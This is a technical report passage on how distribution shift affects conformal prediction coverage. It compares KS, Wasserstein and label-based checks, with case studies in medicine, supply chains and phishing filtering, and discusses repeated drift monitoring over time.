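A distance between input distributions can bound the loss of coverage only with an additional assumption, such as pure covariate shift, where the distribution of outcomes given inputs stays the same. The score is a function of the inputs and the outcome, so the total variation distance between the score distributions is at most the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. Under pure covariate shift, this joint distance equals the total variation distance between the input distributions.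 However, the analyst must know that the assumption holds, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. She must also estimate a total variation distance over all input columns together, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* describes this as impractical without access to the densities. Separate KS distances for each column are no substitute, since they do not capture how the columns relate.

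With scores, the bound holds for covariate shift, label shift, conditional shift or any mixture of the three.

### From the observed statistic to the true distance

The bound also requires the true distance d, but an analyst has only the KS statistic D from two samples. D can be smaller or larger than d, so she needs to subtract an upper confidence limit for d from 90% instead of D itself.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, named after the three statisticians who published its first version in 1956, provides one. It limits how far an empirical distribution function strays from the true one. For n independent draws from any distribution,

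P(max over s of |F̂(s) − F(s)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To get a 95% limit, allow each of the two samples an error probability of 0.025. Setting the right-hand side equal to 0.025 and solving for ε gives

ε(n) = √(ln(80)/(2n)),

which is 0.047 for n = 1,000. At every score, the gap between F and G is at most the gap between F and F̂, plus the gap between F̂ and Ĝ, plus the gap between Ĝ and G. With probability at least 95%, therefore,

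d ≤ D + ε(n) + ε(m).

Suppose the courier company has 1,000 scores in each sample and observes D = 0.03. The critical value at γ = 0.05 is 0.061 and the p-value is about 0.76, so the test does not detect a shift. Yet the upper limit for the true distance is 0.03 + 0.047 + 0.047, or about 0.12, so average coverage could be as low as 78%. For a 99% target, the error rate could be as high as 13% instead of 1%.

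The table shows how much loss remains possible when the KS test narrowly fails to reject at γ = 0.05.

| Scores in each sample | Largest non-significant KS statistic | 95% upper limit for the KS distance | Lowest average coverage for a 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.154 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 85% |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 88.5% |

Even when nothing has shifted, a company would typically need about 44,000 scores in each sample to show that coverage has fallen by at most two percentage points. As with the critical value, extra deployment data cannot make up for a small calibration set, because ε(n) stays at 0.047 with 1,000 calibration scores.

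These limits are conservative because they allow for both samples having their largest errors at the same score and in opposite directions. If the two distributions are nearly equal, adding the critical value of 0.061 to D would be about enough, and the upper limit in the courier example would be 0.09 instead of 0.12. The one-sided version of the inequality also gives a slightly tighter limit. Coverage can fall only where F exceeds G, so the analyst can add 0.043 to D⁺ for each sample of 1,000. All versions require independent draws.

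The same calculation gives a lower limit on the true distance, D − ε(n) − ε(m). If D is 0.20 with 1,000 scores in each sample, the true distance is at least 0.11. This is strong evidence of a substantial shift in the scores, but not of under-coverage, because the largest gap may be far from the threshold or in the direction that does not reduce coverage.

The KS limit is valid for every target level at once, so its margin is wider than necessary for a company that cares about only one level. Such a company already needs the true outcomes to compute the scores, so it can also count how many fell outside their intervals, as the next section describes. The KS limit is most useful when a company offers intervals at several levels or has not yet chosen one.

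### Two significant shifts that cost no coverage

In the first case, the distributions differ in the middle and agree at the threshold. Suppose half the courier's calibration errors are at most 4 minutes and 90% are at most 9 minutes. After the company changes its route planner, only 35% of errors are at most 4 minutes, but 90% are still at most 9. Errors between 4 and 9 minutes have replaced some of the smaller ones.

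The gap at the median is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a KS statistic of 0.15 has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A one-sided test for larger deployment scores also rejects, because the scores shifted upward. Under the KS bound, coverage could be as low as 75%. But the gap at 9 minutes is zero, so a threshold of 9 minutes still covers 90% of deliveries.

An estimated threshold is rarely exactly 9 minutes, so the gap at nearby scores slightly affects coverage. Suppose the gap shrinks steadily from 0.15 at the median to zero at the 90% quantile and stays at zero beyond it. With n = 1,000, the threshold usually falls between about the 89% and 91% quantiles. Coverage then falls by about 0.14 percentage points on average, to 89.9%.

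Whether this shift does harm depends on the target coverage. If the company had promised 50% intervals, with a threshold of 4 minutes, coverage would now be 35%. The KS distance is the same for both products, so the KS bound is too.

In the second case, the scores become smaller throughout. The better thermometer, for example, shrinks every absolute residual by the same factor, so G lies above F at every positive score. The KS distance between F and G is 0.17. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a KS statistic of that size has a p-value below 10⁻¹², yet coverage rises to 98%.

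This shift leaves the station's intervals 43% wider than they need to be, but it doesn't cause under-coverage. The station still reports intervals of ±1.645 °C, when ±1.15 °C would now be enough for 90% coverage. Narrower intervals would help someone deciding whether to salt the roads tonight, so the station has a reason to recalibrate even though its guarantee still holds.

The one-sided statistic D⁺ can distinguish the second case from a harmful shift, because its population value in that case is zero. It cannot distinguish the first case from a harmful shift, which an analyst can do only by looking at the gap near the threshold.

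### Wasserstein bounds

The KS distance records the height of the largest gap and ignores how far the scores have moved. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. For scores, it is the total area between the two distribution functions,

W = ∫ |F(s) − G(s)| ds.

It also equals the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies such problems. The distance has the same units as the scores, such as minutes or degrees.

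Xu and colleagues use it to bound the coverage gap. They assume that the density of the calibration scores never exceeds some number L and that the calibration set is large enough for F(q) to be practically 1 − α. Then

|F(q) − G(q)| ≤ d ≤ √(2LW).

The second inequality has a geometric explanation. Suppose F lies above G by d at some score. As the score decreases from there, F falls at a rate of at most L and G cannot rise, so the gap closes no faster than L per unit. The area between F and G, and therefore W, is at least that of a triangle with height d and width d/L, which is d²/(2L). If G lies above F, the same argument works as the score increases.

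The Wasserstein bound is derived through the KS distance, so it can never be tighter than the KS bound. Its square root makes it especially loose for small shifts. If all absolute residuals at the weather station grew by 1%, the KS distance would be about 0.005, but the Wasserstein bound would allow coverage to fall by as much as 11 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance mainly because total variation distance doesn't reflect where distributions differ. Suppose a tenth of the courier's errors move from 2 minutes to 3, or from 2 minutes to 20. The total variation distance and the KS distance are both 0.1 in either case. With a 9-minute threshold, the first shift leaves coverage unchanged and the second lowers it by ten percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 minutes in the first case and 1.8 in the second. But it doesn't depend on the threshold either.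 If the errors moved to 200 minutes instead of 20, it would be about 11 times as large, with no further loss of coverage.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the Wasserstein distance follows the coverage gap in practice, using six regression datasets on aircraft-wing noise, traffic speed and the spread of epidemics. For many test sets with different shifts, they averaged the coverage gap over targets from 10% to 90% and compared it with several distances between the score distributions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the test sets in the same order, was between 0.57 and 0.90 for the Wasserstein distance. For total variation it was between 0.37 and 0.88, and it was lower than for the Wasserstein distance on five of the six datasets. The comparison did not include the KS distance. The correlations measure how well a distance orders the shifts, so a distance could have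 a high correlation even if the bound were many times larger than the actual gap.

The bound is harder to compute from samples than the KS bound. Xu and colleagues give a finite-sample version, but they prove only that its constants exist, without giving their values, so an analyst cannot compute this version without further work.

They also split the Wasserstein distance into a part from covariate shift and a part from conditional shift. The first part is at most the Wasserstein distance between the input distributions times the fastest rate at which the score changes with the input. This connects the distance between inputs to coverage, provided the score varies smoothly. However, the split treats the outcome as a fixed function of the inputs. For the worn thermometer, where only the noise has grown, both parts would be zero even though coverage falls by 17 points.

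### Averaging over all targets

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* bounds a different quantity, the total coverage gap. This is the absolute change in coverage averaged over all miscoverage rates α between 0 and 1. With f for the density of the calibration scores, the result is

total coverage gap ≤ ∫ f(s) |F(s) − G(s)| ds ≤ (maximum of f) × W.

The middle expression is the average vertical gap between F and G at a randomly chosen calibration score. This makes sense because a threshold for a random α is like a random calibration score. To estimate it, an analyst replaces F and G with their empirical versions and f with a smoothed density estimate. If the draws are independent, adding ε(n) and ε(m) from the previous calculation again gives a 95% upper limit.

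The following figures are for the worn thermometer, with known distributions and a large calibration set.

| Quantity | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual loss at the 90% target | 17 |
| KS bound | 19 |
| Total variation bound with the factor of two | 39 |
| Wasserstein bound √(2LW) | 80 |
| Actual gap averaged over all targets | 13 |
| Bound on the average, from the weighted vertical gap | 13 |
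| Bound on the average, from the Wasserstein distance | 32 |

The weighted gap matches the actual average loss of coverage because the shift has the same direction at every score. But this average is smaller than the loss at 90%, so a company that promised 90% coverage cannot use it as an upper limit on its loss. The average is a good summary for someone with no particular coverage target.

### A bound without labels

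All the bounds so far need deployment scores, and therefore outcomes. The same optimal-transport paper gives a bound for unlabelled deployment data. In classification, the analyst doesn't know the true class but can compute the score of every possible class for each new case, and the true score must be one of them.

She then builds two artificial samples, one with the smallest score of each case and one with the largest. The unknown distribution function G must lie between theirs. Write G_low for the distribution function of the smallest scores and G_high for that of the largest, so that G_high ≤ G ≤ G_low at every score. By the triangle inequality, the total coverage gap is at most

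½ ∫ f × (|F − G_high| + |F − G_low| + G_low − G_high) ds.

Every term can be computed without labels. The last two terms give the width of the band between the artificial distributions, so the bound can be small only if the band is narrow.

At a threshold q, the upper edge of the band, G_low(q), is the share of cases whose prediction set contains at least one class, and the lower edge, G_high(q), is the share whose set contains every class. For example, the pneumonia classifier might use one minus the predicted probability as its score, with a threshold of 0.6. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.8 then has scores of 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.8 for no pneumonia, so the set contains only pneumonia. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.55 has scores of 0.45 and 0.55, so the set contains both answers. If 30% of patients in deployment receive both answers and the rest receive one,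 coverage is between 30% and 100%. With a thousand classes, hardly any set contains them all, so the lower edge is practically zero.

The paper also tries a narrower band. It replaces the smallest score with the score of a class drawn at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities, and the largest with the score of a class drawn uniformly from all classes. The first choice would be right if the predicted probabilities were correct, and the second represents a classifier that does no better than random guessing. The true distribution lay between the two in most of the experiments, including one on photographs with added noise, but nothing guarantees this. If a conditional shift makes the classifier assign high probabilities to wrong classes, the true classes can have larger scores than uniformly drawn ones, and G falls outside the band.

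In regression, a numerical outcome has no finite list of possible values, so the paper splits the range of outcomes into bins (50 in its simulated example) and treats each bin as a class.

The experiments used these bounds mainly as a target for reweighting the calibration data to restore coverage, which a later section describes. The bounds were less useful for estimating lost coverage. The paper derives a version for one chosen α and reports that, in preliminary experiments, it was loose and of little practical use unless the artificial distributions were close to the true one. More unlabelled data would not solve this. Without an assumption about how outcomes depend on inputs, the single answers given for the 70% of patients could all be right or all be wrong, and the unlabelled data would look the same.

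## Checking with labels whether coverage has fallen

Measuring coverage is the most direct way to find out whether it has fallen. The courier company draws a random sample of m recent deliveries, waits for the parcels to arrive, and counts the misses, meaning deliveries whose true time fell outside the interval. This count estimates the gap between the two score distributions at the threshold, whereas the KS distance only gives an upper bound on that gap.

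### From a count of misses to an interval for coverage

With the threshold fixed, each of m independent deliveries has the same probability of a miss, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. Suppose 80 of 500 deliveries miss. The estimated coverage is 84%, and the exact 95% binomial confidence interval runs from 80.5% to 87.1%. This range contains every coverage level at which 80 misses would not be surprisingly many or few. The promised 90% is above the range, so the company has good evidence that its prediction intervals now cover less than 90% of deliveries.

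At 90% coverage, about 860 labelled deliveries give an interval of plus or minus two percentage points, and about 3,500 give plus or minus one point. With the KS bound, the company needed about 44,000 scores in each sample to rule out a coverage loss of more than two points.

A 99% target takes more labels to check because misses are rarer. Even with no misses, the company would need 299 labelled deliveries to claim with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%. Checking coverage within groups also takes many labels. With 50 labelled deliveries from one district, the interval for that district's coverage is about eight percentage points either way.

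Like the KS test, the formula assumes independent cases, so the interval is too narrow if half the sample comes from one snowy afternoon.

### Two questions about one count

The company can use its 500 deliveries to check whether this particular threshold covers 90% of deliveries now. It can also check whether the number of misses would be surprising if calibration and deployment data were exchangeable. The answers can differ because the company estimated the threshold from a finite calibration set, which may have been unrepresentative by chance.

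For the first question, the null hypothesis is that the number of misses is binomial with probability 0.1. For the second, the miss probability is itself random. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest calibration score, and without a shift its coverage follows the Beta(451, 50) distribution from the start of this report. The number of misses is then beta-binomial, which means binomial with a probability that follows a Beta distribution. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes the number of covered cases as binomial given the calibration set and beta-binomial when averaged over calibration sets.

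With p for the average miss probability, about 0.1 here, the beta-binomial variance is

m p (1 − p) × (n + 1 + m)/(n + 2).

The last factor is close to 2 when n = m, so the standard deviation is 9.5 misses instead of the binomial 6.7. If the calibration set is much larger than the labelled sample, the factor is close to 1 and the two versions give nearly the same result.

| Misses among 500 | Probability if this threshold covers exactly 90% | Probability if the data are exchangeable |
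|---|---|---|
| 62 or more | 5% | 11% |
| 65 or more | 2% | 7% |
| 80 or more | 0.002% | 0.2% |

With 65 misses, the company has good evidence that its threshold covers less than 90%, but only weak evidence of a shift. Low coverage affects its customers whether or not there was a shift, so it should raise the threshold. It has less reason to search for a closed bridge or a change in traffic. If the company used the binomial version to test for a shift at γ = 0.05, it would raise an alarm at 62 misses, and its false-alarm rate would be 11%.

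According to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023), the beta-binomial law requires only exchangeability and scores without ties. The misses don't have to be independent, and they aren't, because every case shares the same threshold. Exchangeability is enough because the number of misses depends only on how the scores rank. With 49 calibration scores above the threshold, at least 80 deliveries miss exactly when the 129 largest of all 1,000 scores include at most 49 from the calibration set. Under exchangeability every order is equally likely, and about half of those 129 should come from each sample.

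The same law helps judge small shortfalls. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a conformal predictor for blood cell images, calibrated on 1,000 images from an external collection and checked on another 1,000. Coverage was 94.6%, which the paper describes as falling short of the 95% target. The beta-binomial standard deviation is about one percentage point at these sizes, so a shortfall of 0.4 points is within ordinary sampling noise.

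A low count can also come from a programming error. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest splitting the available data at random many times, recalibrating each time, and comparing the average coverage with the beta-binomial mean. With n = m = 500, the average over 100 independent splits would have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A larger discrepancy suggests an error in the code, because random splits of one dataset contain no shift.

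### Power against a shift in the tail

Suppose the errors on 6% of deliveries move from a little under the 9-minute threshold to well above it, and nothing else changes. Miscoverage rises from 10% to 16%, and the KS distance is 0.06. With 500 scores in each sample, the critical value of the KS test is about 0.086, so the test rejects only when sampling error pushes the observed distance above that value. It detects this shift in roughly a fifth to a quarter of repetitions, depending on the shape of the tail. The one-sided version would also miss it more than half the time.

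The count of misses should rise from about 50 to about 80, which is three standard deviations above the beta-binomial mean. A one-sided test at γ = 0.05 rejects at 67 or more misses and detects the shift about 90% of the time. A two-sided test detects it about 80% of the time. The KS test has less power on the same 1,000 scores because it is less sensitive to differences in the tails.

The comparison reverses if the shift affects only the middle of the distribution. In the earlier example where the gap was 0.15 at the median and zero at 9 minutes, the KS test would almost certainly reject with 1,000 scores in each sample, while the count of misses would hardly change. The KS test is better here for detecting whether anything has changed, but the count is better for checking the coverage of 90% intervals, which has not changed.

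### Late and missing labels

These calculations need labels for a random sample of cases, and labels often arrive late. If the courier company checks at 5 pm on the parcels that left since 4 pm, those that have arrived are mostly the quick ones. Parcels still on the road are more likely to fall outside their prediction intervals, so coverage among the arrivals looks too high. The company should choose its sample by departure time and wait for every parcel in it. It can count some misses early, since a parcel still out after its interval ends has already missed.

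With loans, the first labels are all defaults, because a borrower can default in the third month but the bank learns of a full repayment only after years. By the time the labels are complete, they describe loans made several years ago.

Some labels never arrive. Suppose the company samples 500 deliveries but recovers only 400 delivery times, 40 of them misses. If the other 100 were all covered, coverage would be 92%, and if none were, it would be 72%. Without knowing why the times are missing, the company can only report this range.

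If the analyst knows how patients were selected for labeling, she can correct for the selection. Suppose a clinic orders a confirmatory test for all 100 patients its model flagged and for a random tenth of the other 900. It finds 30 misses among the flagged patients and 5 among the 90 others tested. The raw miss rate is 35/190, or 18%. But each of those 5 misses represents ten patients, so the estimated total is 30 + 50 = 80 misses among 1,000 patients, or 8%. This estimate is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, and much of that uncertainty comes from the 5 misses that were scaled up.

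The calibration set can have the same problem. Bista and colleagues calibrate their phishing filter only on emails confirmed as legitimate. They point out that these emails come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews and customers' confirmations, none of which selects at random. They recommend matching the mix of emails in the calibration and test data, for instance the share with full technical headers. This corrects for the matched characteristics, but not for others that affect the scores.

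### Kidney disease: a collapse with several causes

The largest losses of coverage in the literature come from moving a model to a different population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) split the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, into 279 for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. Eniolade trained five classifiers to recognise chronic kidney disease, set a coverage target of 90%, and then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

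| Classifier | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Boston patients with an empty prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 1% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 20% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97% | 23% | 53% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 0% |

Small samples cannot explain the drop in coverage in Boston. Even for naive Bayes, which covered 24 of the 97 patients, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 35%. The study ran no hypothesis tests, but its coverage figures imply that a KS test comparing the calibration and Boston scores would have been significant. At least 55 of the 60 calibration scores are at or below the threshold, compared with at most a quarter of the Boston scores, so the KS statistic is at least 0.67. The critical value for these sample sizes is 0.22.

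Eniolade attributes the 80% coverage for logistic regression in Vellore to the model's inaccurate probabilities, but the coverage guarantee doesn't require accurate ones. With 60 calibration patients, the beta-binomial law gives 12 or more misses among 61 test patients about 6% of the time, so one such result among five models is unremarkable.

The disease affected 62.5% of patients in Vellore and 23.7% in Boston. The Boston data also lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled with typical values from Vellore. In Boston, the models no longer ranked patients better than chance. Logistic regression gave every patient there a single answer and covered 23 of them, the same number as had the disease, which suggests that it answered "kidney disease" nearly every time.

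Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test and warns against treating it as an estimate of performance in any real clinic. The Boston records are a free demonstration extract meant for testing software. The study shows how far coverage can fall when several conditions fail together, but it can't separate their effects.

For the gradient-boosted trees, the failure would have been detectable without labels, because 53% of the prediction sets were empty and coverage therefore could not exceed 47%. Logistic regression produced no empty sets, and its failure was detectable only by comparing the sets with the true diagnoses.

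### COVID-19: KS statistics next to coverage

Lee's supply-chain study has far larger samples and reports KS statistics and coverage for the same tasks. The five tasks on whole orders had 35,737 calibration cases and 88,942 test cases, and the three on single items had about four times as many. The KS statistics compare calibration scores with test scores. "Before" means held-back data from February to July 2020, and "after" means the later months.

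| What the model predicts | KS statistic | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 0.994 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Shipping condition | 0.956 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 0.748 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Plant | 0.741 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Sales group | 0.676 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 0.633 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms, single item | 0.559 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
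| Shipping point | 0.505 | 91.2% | 72.7% |

Every KS test rejected with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. The task with the largest KS statistic lost almost no coverage. Almost all its scores were close to 1 in both periods, and when scores are packed that tightly, a tiny movement can separate two distributions almost completely. Payment terms and plant had nearly the same KS statistic, but one lost 77 points of coverage and the other lost 11.

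Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between the KS statistic and the loss of coverage is 0.02. Without the sales-office task it is 0.54, so eight tasks are too few to show how well the statistic predicts loss of coverage in general. Lee also computed the KS statistics from one trained model per task but averaged coverage over 50. For the shipping-point task, the average loss was 18.5 percentage points and the median only 1.2, because most of the 50 models kept their coverage while a few lost much of it.

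Lee repeated the exercise on data from before the pandemic, training on 2018 and testing on the second half of 2019. The losses were between 0 and 2 points, which supports the view that the pandemic caused most of the later losses.

The choice of model affected coverage as much as the shift did. On shipping conditions, the main model lost 72 percentage points of coverage, while CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, lost 1. On shipping points, however, CatBoost lost 62 percentage points. A KS test on the inputs would have given the same result for both models, so it could not have shown which would lose more coverage.

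### Phishing: a large shift with a small effect

Bista and colleagues measured false alarms rather than the coverage of prediction sets. Their filter calibrates on legitimate emails and should flag at most 1% of new ones, which is the same as covering at least 99% of them. On 3,911 legitimate test emails from the same sources as the 2,000 calibration emails, it flagged 0.6% with BERT, a small fine-tuned language model, 0.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.1% with GPT-4o.

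The team then calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on another. The false-alarm rate was 2.1% with BERT when they calibrated on emails from the company Enron and tested on 801 emails from the SpamAssassin collection. It was 1.7% with GPT-4o when they calibrated on SpamAssassin emails and tested on 3,110 Enron emails. The other three reported rates were between 0 and 0.8%, within the target.

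They ran no KS test, but a simple classifier identified which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, using only the text. The inputs had therefore shifted about as much as possible, yet the error rate stayed within its limit in three of five comparisons and roughly doubled in the other two.

Even the doubling is uncertain for GPT-4o. SpamAssassin supplied about a fifth of the legitimate test emails. If it also supplied a fifth of the calibration emails, the threshold came from only about 400 scores, and a 1% threshold depends on roughly the four largest scores. If there were no ties, the beta-binomial distribution would give a rate of 1.7% or more about one time in twelve without any shift. GPT-4o's many ties make the method more conservative, so the true probability is probably lower.

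### Other studies with a shift test or several targets

Biomedical studies have also found a significant shift without excess errors. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) studied a model that assigns molecular subtypes. A kernel test found a significant difference between their data and external samples (p = 0.017), but at the 95% confidence level only 26 of 789 external predictions (3.3%) were wrong, below the 5% the method allows.

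Some researchers compare the distributions by eye. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* plots the losses for 870 proteins from one period and 994 from the next, and cites the near overlap of the curves as evidence of approximate exchangeability. But even if the curves were identical, the underlying distributions could still differ by a KS distance of almost 0.10 at these sample sizes, according to the conservative limit from the previous section.

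How far coverage falls short under a given shift can depend on the target. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied pancreatic cancer models to a different group of patients. All four conformal methods reached at most about 85% coverage when the target was 95%, but at least 81% when it was 80%. Their prediction sets nearly always contained one class or none, so coverage could hardly exceed the model's accuracy. *KMM-CP* (2026) found a similar pattern in predictions of the toxicity and biological activity of chemicals. Under covariate shift, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its target coverage, and the shortfall grew as the target rose from 50% to 95%.

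In the pancreatic study, a method weighted to correct for covariate shift did no better than its unweighted counterpart, possibly because the relationship between inputs and subtypes had changed too. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a KS test for this. The analyst weights each calibration score by how common its inputs are in deployment relative to calibration, then compares the weighted distribution with the scores of a small labelled deployment sample. If the shift is purely a covariate shift and the weights are right, both samples estimate the same distribution. A significant gap indicates that at least one of these assumptions is false. A small gap doesn't prove that both are true, since two errors can cancel in the distribution of scores.

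### Tests for harmful shift

When labels are unavailable, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends looking for signs that the model has got worse, rather than for any change in distribution.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, proposed the Detectron, a test that looks for deployment inputs on which two models disagree despite fitting the training data equally well. Any model that fits the training data well should give the right answer where those data determine it, so if two such models disagree on an input, there is little reason to trust either prediction.

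1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed one. Reward it for correct answers on the training data and for disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the deployment sample.
2. Set aside the deployment cases on which it disagrees, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat up to five times.
3. Compute the share of deployment cases on which at least one new classifier disagreed.
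4. Repeat all of this 100 times with unused samples of the same size from the original source.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the deployment sample exceeds the 95% quantile of those 100 shares.

The reward for disagreement has to be small, or training would produce classifiers that disagree more but are less accurate. With m deployment cases, each disagreement has weight 1/(m+1), so disagreeing on all of them counts slightly less than one correct answer on the training data. With more than two classes, the training rule moves probability away from the deployed classifier's answer and spreads it evenly over the other classes.

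A second version averages the new and old classifiers' probabilities and measures how uncertain the result is. It uses a KS test to compare this uncertainty between deployment and original cases, and again sets the cutoff from samples without a shift.

The experiments used three real shifts that clearly reduced accuracy: a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, tissue slides from other hospitals, and heart-disease records from other health systems. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each method detected the shift, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

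| Data | Deployment cases | KS tests on softmax outputs | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 7% | 37% | 35% |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 12% | 83% | 92% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 16% | 97% | 97% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records | 10 | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart-disease records | 50 | 46% | 82% | 100% |

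In 2022 these were the best results for such small samples. The advantage shrank as samples grew. On the heart-disease records, a domain classifier matched the Detectron at about 40 patients, and the KS tests did at about 100. The Detectron also needs much more computation, because it trains new models for every test.

However, these experiments don't show that the test ignores harmless shifts. Every shift in them was harmful, and the team measured false alarms only on samples with no shift. Their theorem proves only that unusually high disagreement implies a covariate shift, not that accuracy has fallen. The deployed classifier may still be right on every case where other classifiers can disagree with it. Conversely, a conditional shift can make all the classifiers wrong together. Ginsberg and colleagues add that the test may miss harmful shifts if the training data don't constrain the type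 of model enough.

Later work tries to fix both the training rule and the guarantee. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that earlier training rules do not reliably maximize disagreement, and proposes a replacement. It tests the new rule inside the Detectron on heart-disease records with five severity levels, because the old and new rules are equivalent with only two classes.

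*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* also relies on disagreement, but states explicitly that a monitor should raise an alarm only for shifts that damage the model. Its method is meant to work without access to the training data after deployment, which helps when a hospital cannot share patient records. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a detector with a similar purpose in 2026, and its frequent alarms on some benign datasets show that the problem remains difficult.

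Lee instead tries to predict vulnerability before any deployment data exist. The measure is the most important input's share of a model's total reliance on its inputs. In the supply-chain study, models with a share above 40% tended to lose the most coverage. The rank correlation between this share and coverage loss was 0.83 over eight tasks, and 0.85 with eight more datasets added. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and a small neural network (0.43). The neural network lost 78 percentage points of coverage on one task even though its most important input had a share of only 28%.

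## Repeating the test while the model is in use

Suppose the courier company runs a KS test every Monday at γ = 0.05, comparing the past week's scores with the calibration scores. If nothing shifted and the 52 tests in a year were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the company would expect two or three false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction works across weeks as it does across classes, with each weekly test run at level γ/52. With 1,000 calibration scores and 200 new scores a week, the correction raises the critical value from 0.105 to 0.151, so the test misses more small shifts.

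The company also has to fix the number of tests in advance. If monitoring has no end date, it can instead give each week a smaller share of γ than the week before, keeping the total at or below 5%. Halving the share every week is a poor choice, because the critical value reaches 0.35 by week 52, compared with 0.19 when the share in week i is proportional to 1/i². Podkopaev and Ramdas tried both schemes on a confidence bound for an average, and both gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

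A limit on false alarms over all time may be stricter than necessary. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead defines the error rate as the chance of at least one false alarm within a moving window of days. A hospital could accept a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in any three-month period.

### An unlucky calibration set stays unlucky

The 93% figure assumes independent tests, but all 52 tests use the same calibration scores. With n calibration scores and m new scores each week, the sampling errors in the gaps for any two weeks have correlation m/(n+m) at every score. For n = 1,000, this is 0.17 with 200 new scores a week and 0.91 with 10,000.

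The dependence concentrates false alarms in fewer calibration sets without changing the expected number of false alarms. The chance of at least one in a year is therefore below 93%, but a company with an unlucky calibration set gets them repeatedly. In about one calibration set in 75, the empirical distribution function differs from the true one by at least 0.05 at some point. With 10,000 new scores a week, the critical value is 0.045, and such a set would cause a false alarm in at least 84% of weeks.

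Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, give the exact law behind this dependence. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n+1 slots. If all scores are independent draws from one distribution, the t-th deployment score falls into slot j with probability

(1 + number of earlier deployment scores in slot j)/(n + t).

The slots start out equally likely to receive a score, and each new score makes its own slot more likely to receive the next one. This process is called a Pólya urn, after an urn where you return each drawn ball together with another of the same colour. The probability rises because a slot that already holds many scores was probably wide from the start, not because the slots change.

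For the courier company, 100 of the 1,001 slots lie above the score threshold, so the first delivery misses with probability 10%. If 150 of the first 1,000 deliveries miss, the probability that the next one misses rises to 250/2,001, or 12.5%, even though nothing has shifted. It rises because so many misses suggest that the threshold was too low from the start.

### Fixed and sliding windows

The company has compared each week with the original calibration set, a fixed reference. It could also compare each week with the week before, a sliding reference. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift monitoring, distinguishes detectors by these and other reference windows. Pullu and colleagues used a fixed reference for the Trendyol data, partly because it needs much less computation, and a sliding one for another dataset.

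A sliding reference can miss gradual drift. Suppose the weather station collects 1,000 independent residuals a week and its thermometer's bias grows by 0.02 °C a week. The KS distance between the signed residuals of successive weeks is 0.008, well below the critical value of 0.061, so a week-to-week test rejects barely more often than it would without drift. After a year the bias is 1.04 °C and coverage has fallen from 90% to 72%. With a fixed reference, the distance exceeds the critical value in about the eighth week, when coverage is still 89.6%.

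One remedy is to leave a gap between the two windows. With a ten-week gap, the KS distance in this example would be 0.088, which is large enough to detect. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), which covers event logs from business processes, describes a method of this kind. According to the survey, the gap length is hard to choose, and the method classifies sudden changes as gradual.

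A test with a sliding reference also detects a sudden shift only briefly, because the two windows look alike again once both lie after the bridge closure. The brief signal helps date the closure, but the score threshold still comes from the old data. A fixed reference suits a prediction guarantee better because it keeps raising alarms until the company recalibrates, but it also raises an alarm every winter, whether or not winter affects coverage.

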